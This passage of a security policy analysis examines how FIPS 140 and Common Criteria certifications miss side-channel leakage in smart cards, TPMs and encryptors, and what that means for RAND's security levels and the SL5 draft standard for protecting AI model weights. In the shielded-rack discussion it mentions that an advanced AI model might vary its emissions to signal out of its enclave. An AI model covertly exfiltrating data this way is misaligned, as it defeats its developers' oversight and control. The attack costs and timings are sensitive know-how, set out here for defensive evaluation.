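The tool also makes it easier to check what a certificate leaves out. In 2025 Švenda searched it for products with quantum-resistant algorithms and found 29 Common Criteria certificates and 20 FIPS 140 certificates. Two of these certificates covered Samsung chips with hardware for such algorithms. One made no security claim for that hardware, and the other put it out of scope, much as the Athena card's certificate had done with its signatures.

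But a product matches an entry in the vulnerability database only if somebody attacked it, succeeded and published. A product with no matches may be excellent, or it may be obscure, hard to buy or protected by a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who counted flaws in August 2024, a month before Roche published, would have found no trace of EUCLEAK in any of those 80 or so evaluations. If products at higher levels turned out to have fewer known flaws, they might be better, or fewer people might be able to get hold of them to test. Automatic matching can also go wrong where names are ambiguous, as they are for the STMicroelectronics chip.

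Švenda has compiled a list of 26 published flaws and attacks on smart cards, TPMs and similar devices from 1996 to 2025. Eleven are side channels, ten are logic errors such as poor randomness or coding mistakes, four involve physically induced faults and one is a mixture. Academics found 16 of them on their own. Evaluation laboratories share the credit for two. The low count probably reflects what laboratories publish more than what they find, since a laboratory that discovers a leak normally tells only its client. The list also omits Minerva, which Švenda helped to discover.

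There is less evidence on how certificates affect buyers. Schneier on Security argued that the USB sticks showed customers reasoning "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure", and that marketing departments encourage this reasoning. This is a plausible opinion from an experienced observer, but nobody had surveyed the sticks' buyers.

Certification could also attract weaker sellers, because a company with a poor product has the most to gain from an official label. Švenda's group has indirect evidence on this. It tested more than 25 hardware wallets, devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, and found no biased keys and no timing leaks. Some of the makers had paid for security audits but had no Common Criteria or FIPS 140 certificate. This is a reason not to assume that an uncertified product is weak, but it doesn't show that certified sellers are worse, because wallets offer few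 functions to test, the timing measurements were coarse, and many wallets contain a security chip that may have its own certificate. Švenda credits much of the result to good open-source code, which wallet makers can copy and patch, while makers of cards and TPMs each write their own code and keep it secret.

### What a compulsory leakage test would have caught

| Case | Certificate | Attacker's access | Time and equipment | Caught by a leakage test? |
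|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | FIPS 140-2 Level 3; Common Criteria EAL4+ | The card | 30 minutes; card reader and laptop | Almost certainly |
| TPM-FAIL (STMicroelectronics chip) | FIPS 140-2, reportedly Level 2; Common Criteria EAL4+ | Control of the computer | 80 minutes; no extra equipment | Probably |
| EUCLEAK | Common Criteria, top two grades for attack resistance | The opened device | Minutes of measurement, up to a day of computing; about €10,000 | Perhaps |
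| ROCA | Common Criteria | The public key only | 140 processor-years | No |
| USB sticks | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | The stick | Immediate; a PC | No |

Minerva is the clearest case. The card's signing time rose steadily with the size of a secret number, and the researchers could see this with a standard card reader. Any reasonable timing test would have detected it.

The leak in the STMicroelectronics chip had much the same pattern, so the same test should have detected it. However, the chip passed Common Criteria, which already required protection against timing attacks. A rule that only required laboratories to consider timing might have changed nothing. The rule would have to specify how many measurements to take, on which operations, and what result counts as a failure, as NIST's missing metrics for FIPS 140-3 are supposed to do.

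A leakage test might or might not have caught EUCLEAK, depending on how strict it was. Roche began to investigate because a sensitive operation visibly varied in duration. A strict test, which fails any product whose timing varies during a secret calculation, would probably have stopped the library in 2010. But variation isn't always exploitable, and a laboratory that knew about Infineon's random number might have accepted it as sufficient protection. The strict test would also reject some harmless products, and vendors would have some reason to complain. But after EUCLEAK, it's hard to trust a judgement that a known variation is harmless, at least for a device that has to stay secure for ten years and can't be updated.

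A mandatory test would have caught two of these five failures, and perhaps a third. Exploiting Minerva or TPM-FAIL took no laboratory equipment, so the test would have stopped many possible attackers. It would have been less effective against someone willing to spend two years on a single chip.

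## Reading RAND's five security levels for model weights

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five classes, defines one security level for each class, and suggests a list of measures for each level. FIPS 140 doesn't define its levels by attacker, so it has no level for withstanding someone who spends two years on a single chip. A developer that claims "SL4" could mean that it can stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop, or that it has taken every measure on SL4's list, and for side channels these can be quite different claims.

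### The attackers behind each level

The attacker classes run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity". Each class has rough limits on people, time and money, and the security level with the same number is supposed to stop attackers in that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
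| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
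| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades | SL5 |

RAND words its goals cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attacks at its level. The SL4 goal covers most standard operations by leading states, but not all, and the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year. If a system had an independent 95% chance of stopping each operation, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded.

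RAND combines money, skill, staff and existing access into a single scale, and advises readers to adjust it when their own attacker doesn't fit. Side-channel attackers often don't fit. Someone who rents the next rack and sets up an antenna may have only an OC2 budget, but they are already a few feet from the module, and much richer attackers would have to work to get that close. Insiders also fit poorly, since they have little money but plenty of access, and RAND groups them with criminal gangs in OC3. A developer that rents space near strangers might reasonably treat those strangers as OC3 too.

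### From expert opinion to a list of measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The other 18 were six government security specialists, six people from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND used these interviews and published cases to draw up a list of 38 "attack vectors", or ways of reaching the weights or getting closer to them. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the data centre. RAND generally included an attack only if there was evidence that somebody had carried it out in the real world. It made exceptions for some attacks that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and for a few that several experts vouched for although the evidence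 wasn't public.

The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough likelihood that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed, taking into account whether that attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The imagined victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any particular defence the attack is meant to beat.

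Based on these scores, a defence against an attack generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. If an attack scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defence goes on the SL4 list. Eight of the 38 attacks follow this general pattern, being probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds to account for how measures interact and for the need for a second defence when one fails.

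A score therefore shows when a defence becomes necessary, but not whether it works. For example, a score of 4 for side-channel attacks by OC4 would describe their chance of success against an ordinary company, not against a shielded room.

Rounding can also hide a warning from a few informed experts. Suppose eight experts give an attack a 1, and two who have seen it done give it a 3. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1, so the rule requires no defence at that level. RAND's scores aren't strict averages (it calls them a "center of mass" of opinion), but any single number can have the same problem. The researchers did disregard claims that contradicted existing evidence, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times, but this doesn't help much with attacks that stay secret.

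### Side channels, level by level

TEMPEST is the US government's name for spying through leaked emissions and for the measures against it. RAND groups TEMPEST attacks with other side-channel attacks, including those that exploit power use, light, sound and the caches (small, fast memories) that programs on one machine may share. The table shows where the lists cover these attacks.

| Level | Measures that name side channels or TEMPEST in the overview | Other measures that make such attacks harder |
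|---|---|---|
| SL1 | None | Cloud data centres with guards |
| SL2 | None | Weights only on servers; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | None | Separate machines for weights and keys; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Protection of the weight storage from "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks" | No devices near the storage; confidential computing |
| SL5 | "Advanced preventive measures", such as added noise and time delays | Complete network isolation; a model that always takes the same time to answer |

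Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data protected while it is processing it and can prove to outsiders what code is running.

Access and risk explain why named protection starts at SL4 better than the cost of equipment does. The researchers who extracted keys from PCs while outside the room used $3,000 of equipment, which an OC2 attacker could afford. But at SL3, anyone walking in from a public space has to pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints before reaching the servers. Few criminals would risk sitting near a guarded building with an antenna when they could send phishing emails from home. A data centre's hardware may also be harder to read than a PC.

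But SL3 is also meant to stop insiders, and a technician may walk past the module every day. An insider usually lacks the skill to discover a new leak, but may need much less skill to exploit a published one. The Minerva attack, for example, took 30 minutes with a card reader and a laptop. It is sensible to ask a developer that claims SL3 what would happen if an employee tried a published attack on the device that holds the key.

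The SL3 measures remove some side channels without naming them. RAND asks that devices holding weights or keys not share a machine with less secure applications or with other organisations, as cloud customers commonly do. This stops an outsider from renting space on the same machine and watching its caches. RAND also suggests sweeping for unauthorised devices about once a month, which is less reassuring because a key can leak in under 11 days even at one bit per hour. Someone who hid a receiver just after one sweep could have the key well before the next, and a sweep of the premises wouldn't find a receiver in the building next door.

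The goal of SL4 is to stop most standard operations by leading states, each with up to 100 people, a year and $10 million. But its measure on emissions covers only the simplest emissions attacks. If an intelligence service routinely uses a better method, a developer could implement the measure and still miss the goal.

RAND could reply that no measure has to work alone. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security, more guards, and a ban on devices near the weights. If those keep every receiver far enough away, protection against simple attacks may be enough. That seems plausible for a building on its own large site, but much less so for a data centre in a city, where the developer doesn't control what happens across the street. The same requirement could therefore provide adequate protection at one site and very little at the other.

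"Simplest" is also hard to check. One assessor might count only attacks made with hobbyist equipment from the next room, while another might count any attack described in a published paper. They could also disagree about what to protect, because the item covers the weight storage setup and the decryption key may sit in a separate module. As with the boundary on a FIPS certificate, the assessor should ask whether the setup includes every device that holds or uses the key.

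SL5 has the most specific measures, including added noise, which makes a signal harder to read, and time delays, which make it harder to link an operation's duration to the secret. The overview also lists formal verification of key hardware components, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The proof may not cover emissions if the specification leaves them out. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would take more research and probably help from national security agencies.

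RAND mentions timing, power and electromagnetic attacks under "side-channel attacks" and also under "penetration of physical hardware security", its heading for attacks on protected devices such as hardware security modules. It says that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the ability to penetrate such devices. A few months later, Roche published EUCLEAK, an attack that took rare expertise and a long time to develop, so RAND was right that such attacks are difficult, but the attacker may not have to be a large organisation.

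A measure's position in the lists doesn't prove what score the experts gave an attack, because the lists were later revised. The entry rule suggests that they gave side-channel attacks a 1 for OC3, but the actual scores are in RAND's capability table. Anyone using the scores to justify a decision should check the table's entries for both side-channel attacks and hardware penetration.

### What would show that the measures work

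The lists include a lot of testing, which gets tougher at each level. At SL1, the developer's own staff look for flaws at least once a year. SL2 requires an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break in. SL3 adds an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the design and code and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers try to get weights out of the system, by hand and automatically, and need experience dealing with intelligence agencies. SL5 adds an active search for crucial vulnerabilities that nobody else has found.

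This is already more than conformance testing, because the testers try to defeat the system. RAND gives an example of why that matters. Many classified networks meant to have no internet connection run automatic tests for unintended communication, and according to one expert, such networks had about 300 of these incidents a year. An auditor who checked only that the design called for isolation would have approved these networks.

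None of the testing entries in the overviews calls for measuring emissions or sets a limit on them. Testers trying to copy weights over the network wouldn't detect a radio signal from the module that holds the key. An elite team could decide to look for one, but a team of only software specialists would also seem to satisfy the wording. The lists also refer to several outside standards, some of which may include their own tests.

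To test the SL4 measure, a tester would have to choose a distance, a set of equipment and a length of time, then try to recover a key under those conditions. A failed attempt would be evidence that the measure protects against attackers with those means. Without such a test, the evidence for SL4 protection against leakage is that the developer has installed the measure and that experts thought it was a good idea.

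RAND says that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial, and it offers its lists of measures to inform security teams, not to overrule them. It suggests using the lists to check whether a developer consistently falls short of what experts would expect. A developer that lacks half the SL3 measures probably can't stop SL3's attackers, unless it has good substitutes. But having all of them doesn't prove that it can. The SL3 overview also names no measure for side channels, so it can't be used to check whether a developer falls short there.

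### Why the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. They agreed much less about physical access, human spies and supply chains. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. According to RAND, opinions differed particularly widely on side channels and large stockpiles of undisclosed software flaws.

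Academics have published thousands of papers on side channels, so the disagreement is more likely about how often anyone uses these attacks outside a laboratory. Much of the evidence on that is secret. The US government has known about leaking emissions since the Second World War, according to RAND, but the first unclassified paper on TEMPEST attacks appeared only in 1985. An expert who relied on public sources in 1980 could reasonably have concluded that the threat was imaginary.

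*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of who was on each side. It extended the 2024 work from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and it drew on 20 specialists consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Some specialists from traditional cybersecurity doubted that side-channel protection, soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought these measures were essential against states.

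The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that the others don't. Their view could also be partly habit, because people who have spent their careers in shielded rooms may regard them as normal, and their employers didn't have to make a profit. The group was also small, with three specialists in hardware security and one in radio attacks. Still, if the worry is a foreign intelligence service, it seems reasonable to give more weight to people who have worked in or against one.

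The newer lists are also more specific about emissions. At the level meant to stop OC4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include radio shielding, noise to mask side channels, and monitoring for radio leaks. They explain that physical protection matters more for know-how than for weights, because a valuable idea can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An encryption key is also small, so the 2026 list may be a better guide than the 2024 list for protecting the device that holds the key to the weights, although that wasn't its purpose.

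Readers can confuse the two sets of levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and their own ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. If a company says only that it is at "level 4", a reader should ask whether that level covers its weights or its insights.

### The case against numbered levels

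Some sceptics argue that formal security levels are a mistake because they treat security as a matter of enforcing a policy, and nobody can write a policy that anticipates everything a good spy might do. An auditor can confirm that guards swept a data centre every month, but a spy may not need to plant anything inside. RAND recounts how the CIA picked up the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Guards who followed instructions to sweep the embassy every day would have found nothing.

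Sceptics also expect companies to weaken any requirement that is inconvenient. Full isolation would make it very hard to sell access to a model, so a company may adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The SL5 list gives some support to this worry, because it asks for a completely isolated network and then for "strict limitation of external connections" to it. Once a list allows exceptions to isolation, people will argue about how many to allow. RAND allows them because customers can't use a model that is cut off from the world, and it recommends developing special hardware for this purpose.

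The most serious doubt is whether any measures could achieve SL5's goal, which is to keep a file in daily use safe for years from a state that has made stealing it a top priority. A few of RAND's own experts seem to have shared this doubt, since they said that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to OC5. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore compromises between people who disagree about the basic problem, whereas the SL1 and SL2 lists reflect broad agreement.

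RAND still has good reasons to use fixed levels, even though general security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That approach works well enough when a company risks only its own money, but the public may be harmed if a dangerous model is stolen, and companies can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. Governments also need common terms for discussing this with companies. Several AI companies had promised stronger security for more capable models, often naming the attackers they meant to stop, without setting out concrete plans for how to do it.

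RAND accepts part of the criticism. It warns that a framework with too many fixed requirements can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs, while one that is too flexible can leave an organisation insecure even if it follows the instructions. It also says that extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, strong software security doesn't compensate for a key module that leaks.

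The sceptics are right that a completed list of measures doesn't prove a company is secure. This matters most at SL4 and SL5, where companies have the strongest incentive to cite the list because so few outsiders can test the result. But the sceptics don't offer a better way for a government to judge today whether a company is taking theft seriously. Without the levels, each company would choose which attackers to defend against and which measures to use, and outsiders would have even less to compare those choices with. It makes more sense to keep the levels and, whenever a company cites the list, to ask for evidence that it can stop the attackers the level describes.

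### Do the scores from 2024 still hold?

RAND describes its scores as estimates of what was feasible at the time, and warns that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. It also gives reasons to think the scores were too low even then. Most advanced operations never become public, so a count of known cases will miss most of them. An attack is also cheaper for a state than its full price suggests, because an agency that has already spent $500,000 developing a technique may be able to use it again for very little.

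Attackers' equipment has probably become cheaper too. RAND notes that the cost of side-channel attacks has fallen over time. Better analysis can also make a large difference without new equipment, as Minerva showed by reanalysing the TPM-FAIL measurements. So a score could go out of date because somebody thought of a better calculation.

AI may speed this up. In 2024, RAND thought AI tools might improve many kinds of hacking, and suspected that targeted phishing emails would be among the first. That doesn't directly show that AI makes it easier to read a key from a radio signal, and a person would still have to carry the antenna past any guards.

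Still, some side-channel attacks need only a program running on the right machine, not an antenna, and an attacker who is better at exploiting software flaws is more likely to get a program there. AI could also help with the analysis, which takes much of the skill in a side-channel attack. A score from 2024 would not reflect either effect.

The attacker classes may also need rethinking. RAND describes OC2 as roughly one capable professional with $10,000 and several weeks. If that person can now use AI to do the work of several specialists, the operation may belong in OC3, even though the budget and the number of people haven't changed. The score for OC2 would still be correct, but it would no longer apply to the lone professional a developer had in mind when it chose SL2.

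In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected new scores for stealing know-how rather than weights, keeping the 2024 definitions of the attacker classes. Their useful addition was to ask experts how well the defences work as well as how feasible the attacks are, and to compare the answers to find levels where protection was too weak or too strong. The results are still opinion, not measurement, but a developer could repeat the exercise every year for the few devices that hold its keys, and include people who have tried to read keys from hardware like its own.

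## Tracing the certificates a weight-security standard relies on

RAND's lists don't require anyone to measure a device's emissions, but they cite other standards, one of which might. To find out, a reader has to follow each reference to a laboratory procedure and check whether the reference requires a certificate or only similar measures.

### From RAND's lists to FIPS 140

RAND asks for the measures in SP 800-171 "or equivalent" at SL3. NIST wrote SP 800-171 for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. Its second revision requires FIPS-validated cryptography wherever a contractor uses encryption to keep that information confidential. The third revision, published in May 2024, leaves the type of cryptography to be specified and only recommends FIPS validation. A developer that cites SP 800-171 should therefore be able to say which revision it followed and,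 if it was the third, what type of cryptography it specified.

At SL4, RAND adds controls commensurate with those in FedRAMP High, the most demanding set in the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for RAND's top level, says that FedRAMP requires FIPS-validated cryptography. The draft itself asks for Level 3 and describes this as deliberately stronger than FedRAMP, so a module at a lower level can presumably satisfy FedRAMP. There may also be no certificate to look up, because RAND doesn't insist on FedRAMP certification.

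At SL5, RAND cites FIPS 140-3 directly for the casing of its proposed device to hold the weights. The text specifies "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard stops at Level 4. The "6" may be a misprint, but a buyer can't order a casing that meets the requirement as written. RAND adds that conformity may not be enough and recommends seeking advice from national security agencies.

So the references at SL3 and SL4 lead to FIPS 140, which a module can pass without anyone testing it for leakage. Other data centre standards are unlikely to fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions, except for classified work.

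### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wrote the draft standard with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch on that level of protection within six months of deciding to. The draft came out in March 2026. An update on June 4 kept the version number at 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About*) and did not change the requirement for encryptors or the list of open questions.

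The draft assumes attackers at RAND's OC5 level (about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion) and lists side-channel attacks among the methods to expect. Its main scenario is a company close to automating its own AI research, which may earn more by using a model for internal research than by serving customers with it. Under that assumption, strict isolation is more practical because the most valuable work no longer needs a connection to the public.

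The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* describes a network that may link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", groups of machines that work directly with the weights and run only approved, signed code. Each enclave stays in one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. People have to carry anything over that limit, such as a full copy of the weights, on encrypted drives.

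All of this equipment sits in shielded rooms built to parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. Racks inside the enclaves need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues say the racks need this because states can extract information from emissions, and because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its emissions to send messages out.

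Where the network leaves a site, traffic passes through two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Each must use a cryptographic module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher, a requirement that the SL5 Task Force's *Cryptographic Protection* page repeats in the June version. Because an encryptor need only "use" a validated module, it can satisfy the rule with a validated chip inside it, and the certificate's boundary may then exclude the rest of the encryptor.

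Level 3 also adds less here than it might elsewhere. Compared with Level 1, it mainly makes the module harder to open without losing the keys, and these encryptors are in rooms that nobody may enter alone. The stronger casing is most useful before the encryptor arrives and after it leaves, such as during delivery or repair. Once the encryptor is installed, leakage is probably a more realistic way to get the key than drilling into the casing.

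### What a leaking encryptor would expose

Suppose both encryptors at a site leak their keys and the attacker can also tap the line between sites, as a major intelligence service normally can. What the attacker gets depends on which key leaks. An encryptor typically has a short-lived key for encrypting traffic and a long-lived key for proving its identity to the encryptor at the other end.

| What leaks | What else the attacker needs | What the attacker could get |
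|---|---|---|
| One encryptor's keys | A tap on the line | Nothing readable, because the other layer still holds |
| Both traffic keys | A tap on the line | Whatever crossed the line while those keys were in use |
| Both identity keys | Control of the line | Possibly a way to pose as another site |
| The key to a transfer drive | The drive, or a copy of it | The complete weights |

Changing the traffic keys often is a good defence against a slow leak. At one bit per hour, an attacker would get only 24 bits of a 256-bit key before the encryptor replaced it at the end of the day. The identity key may stay the same for months or years, which is long enough for a slow leak to reveal all of it. An attacker with both identity keys could perhaps send traffic into a network whose security depends on having no outside connections. The draft doesn't set key lifetimes.

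The traffic itself is valuable. Most research takes place outside the enclaves, so the lines between sites would carry code, experimental results and some of the models' output. The assets that Thiergart and colleagues want protected include research that could help a rival build a comparable model and outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation.

The weights are much better protected, because enclaves at different sites have no direct connection and the cap limits what leaves each one. An attacker who broke the encryption on the line would still need a person or program inside the enclave to send the weights out slowly.

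The draft does not set the cap that determines how slowly an attacker could copy the weights. RAND's example for SL4 is a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND advises planning for a copy a tenth of the full size, which would take only two years. An SL5 attacker has several years, so an SL5 cap probably needs to be much tighter than RAND's SL4 example.

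Each drive may carry a complete copy of the weights that the cap is meant to keep in. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" for the drives, and two people must approve operations on the weights or their keys. But the Level 3 requirement covers only the network encryptors. For other uses of cryptography, the draft defers to general frameworks such as CNSSI 1253, a set of rules for US national security systems that calls for FIPS-validated cryptography on all components that support it. The device that encrypts a drive holding all the weights could therefore have a lower-level certificate than the network encryptor that protects a researcher's email.

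Holding drives to a lower level than encryptors may be defensible, because a thief needs the drive itself, while anyone along the route can tap a cable. But a thief who briefly takes a drive and copies it can keep the copy for as long as it takes to get the key. Holding the drives to at least the same level as the encryptors would be simple. A leakage test would be more valuable for the devices that hold the drives' keys than for almost anything else on the network.

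### How far shielding helps

An attacker needs measurements of the equipment as well as a tap. If the encryptors sit deep inside a shielded building, someone in the street probably can't pick up their radio emissions, even if the encryptors leak badly. The rooms also have dedicated power conditioning to stop anyone from inferring the equipment's activity from the power line. These measures protect even devices that nobody has tested, which is an advantage over relying on each device's own defences.

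These measures have limits. The 100-decibel racks are compulsory only for enclave systems that process the protected models, so the encryptors, which are at the edge of the site, get the room's shielding but not necessarily a shielded rack. An insider, or a receiver hidden in the equipment before delivery, would already be inside the room's shielding.

Shielding also can't hide when encrypted messages appear on the cable that leaves the room. Somebody who taps the cable can record those times, and if an encryptor's speed depends on its key, they may reveal something about the key. The outer encryptor probably masks much of the inner one's timing, but nothing masks the outer one's. For SL5, RAND suggests adding noise and time delays to external connections, which would make this attack harder. The SL5 draft standard has no equivalent rule for the links between sites. It does call for hardened,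 alarmed conduits for traffic from the enclaves, but its overview describes these as protection for nearby connections, and they can't protect a line that crosses a continent.

### Why two suppliers can share one gap

The rule about two suppliers comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two". An attacker who breaks the outer encryptor finds only more encrypted data, so the rule protects against a mistake that only one supplier makes, such as a firmware bug or a badly designed key store.

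Suppose each encryptor has a one in ten chance of a leak that the attacker can use. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both leak is one in a hundred, a tenfold improvement over a single encryptor.

The chances aren't independent if both encryptors share a weakness. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that the attacker has a technique that works on any encryptor not tested against it. Then either both encryptors leak or neither does, and the chance stays at one in ten however many untested encryptors the developer installs. FIPS 140-3 creates this kind of risk because it lets both suppliers reach Level 3 without a leakage test, so the second certificate adds no evidence about leakage.

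The encryptors may also share parts. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different companies producing the encryptors, but both companies could still buy the same security chip or software library. In the Minerva case, one shared component probably put the same leak in several sellers' cards. The draft asks developers to look into their suppliers' own suppliers, so a careful buyer could discover shared parts. The buyer should compare the chips and libraries inside the two products before counting them as two independent defences.

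A second supplier is useful even with a shared gap in testing, because leaks differ from product to product and the attacker may have to develop two attacks. Having to do the work behind EUCLEAK twice would deter many attackers, but an operation with 1,000 experts can assign a team to each encryptor. Against that opponent, measuring the leakage of the two encryptors would probably add more security than buying a third.

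The SL5 Task Force isn't certain that Level 3 is enough either. On its *Open Questions* page, it asks whether Level 3 suffices for the stated attackers, compared with Type 1 encryptors, which NSA certifies itself and which are available to the US government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 a higher standard and suggest that it may be preferable where the government cooperates, but they don't explain how the tests differ. NSA probably considers emissions when certifying Type 1, since it also wrote the main US document on testing for them, but a developer should confirm this before relying on Type 1 to address leakage.

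The task force also doubts, more broadly, whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series. If none can, training one model across distant sites becomes very awkward. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites might, for example, synchronise once a day using drives carried between them. A company that wants to combine several data centres for one training run would have a strong commercial reason to prefer the view that long-distance connections can be secure.

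### Requirements with no leakage test

The encryptors at least have a named certificate. The table lists the draft's other hardware requirements and any test named for each. AI accelerators are the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI models.

| Requirement | Test or document it names | Would it reveal a leaking device? |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms | TEMPEST/1-92, an NSA document on emissions tests | Perhaps, if somebody tests the devices as well as the room |
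| Shielded racks | NSA 94-106, a specification for shielded enclosures | No, it covers the shield and not the equipment inside |
| Accelerators before acceptance | Checks on a sample of memory isolation, proof of identity and rejection of unsigned code | No |
| Accelerator key stores | None | No test |
| Accelerator tamper protection | None; the developer chooses the mechanisms | No test |

TEMPEST/1-92, whose full title includes "Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements", is the only reference here that leads to an emissions test. But Thiergart and colleagues cite it for protecting rooms through shielding and power conditioning, and don't ask for a laboratory result for each encryptor or accelerator. A developer could add that requirement without looking for a new standard.

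The key stores are the most worrying omission. Each accelerator must keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot access, even if an attacker has taken over the host. NIST's example of a protected key store is a TPM. The chip in TPM-FAIL would have met this requirement because nobody read its key storage, but its timing still revealed the key.

General frameworks may still require FIPS-validated cryptography for these components. *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information, which combines FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 and other control sets. FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 both require cryptography validated by the same FIPS 140 tests, so they are not separate layers of checking, and the second requirement adds no evidence about leakage.

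A reader would most expect to find a leakage test in SA-11, "Developer Testing and Evaluation", where "developer" means whoever makes the component. The draft is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. SA-11 in that catalogue requires the maker to plan and run tests, produce evidence of the results and correct any flaws. The buyer decides how deep the tests go and what they cover.

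Thiergart and colleagues add only two sentences to SA-11, which refer to NIST's supply chain guidance and list counterfeit detection, checks on where components came from, examination of settings, and physical inspection. These are good ways to find fake or altered devices, a serious worry when the opponent is a state. But the Athena card in the Minerva case would probably have passed all four, since it was a genuine product that leaked in normal use.

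A buyer could fill in the blanks in SA-11 to require that the maker test for leakage, take a stated number of measurements and provide the evidence. SA-4, the control for purchase contracts, includes acceptance criteria, so the buyer could also make payment depend on the result. A developer that claims to follow the draft should be able to show what it wrote for both controls, though it may still comply if it wrote nothing about leakage.

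### Who certifies the rooms

Since nobody has to test the devices for leakage, protection against it depends heavily on the shielded rooms. In government, an official outside the project normally accredits such a room. The draft gives this job to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. RAND likewise asks for protection equivalent to what top secret material receives, but considers government accreditation unnecessary.

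The SL5 Task Force lists as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It has good reason to ask, since a security officer may have to tell colleagues, who may also decide the officer's pay, that a building worth billions can't open because a door seal leaks. Under self-certification, the officer is the only person who has to approve the one measure that makes up for untested encryptors.

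Private companies may have little choice, because a government has no duty to accredit rooms that don't hold its secrets. Shielding is also easier to check than many other things a security officer vouches for. An engineer can put a transmitter on one side of a wall and a receiver on the other, and an outside firm could repeat the measurement. Publishing who took the measurements, and when, would remove much of the doubt without the government's help. The measurements would have to be repeated over time, since a new cable or a worn door can weaken the shielding of a room that passed.

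The required result is also unsettled, because the task force has yet to decide how strict the emissions rules for rooms should be, how much the racks must weaken a signal, and how to separate power and cooling that several secure areas share. Two developers could reasonably make different choices on each and both say they had followed version 0.1. More detailed rules may be on the way. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 that covers emissions from frontier AI data centres. It also lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard".

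Thiergart and colleagues deliberately limited version 0.1 to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A developer can hire a laboratory fairly late but cannot quickly add a shielded room to a data centre. They also expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply, so it would be unfair to judge version 0.1 as if it were finished.

But that reasoning doesn't justify leaving out a leakage requirement for chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that makers must build in security features before a chip's design is final, and that buyers can't influence it afterwards. Side-channel resistance is partly built in this way. If a laboratory finds in 2028 that an accelerator's key store leaks, the developer may have to wait for the next generation of chips. An encryptor might be quicker to fix, but it would then need a new certificate, which can take more than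 a year. Either delay is too long for a plan to switch on SL5 within six months, so the next version of the standard should at least tell buyers to ask chip makers for leakage results now.

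## Finding out what AI hardware is known to leak

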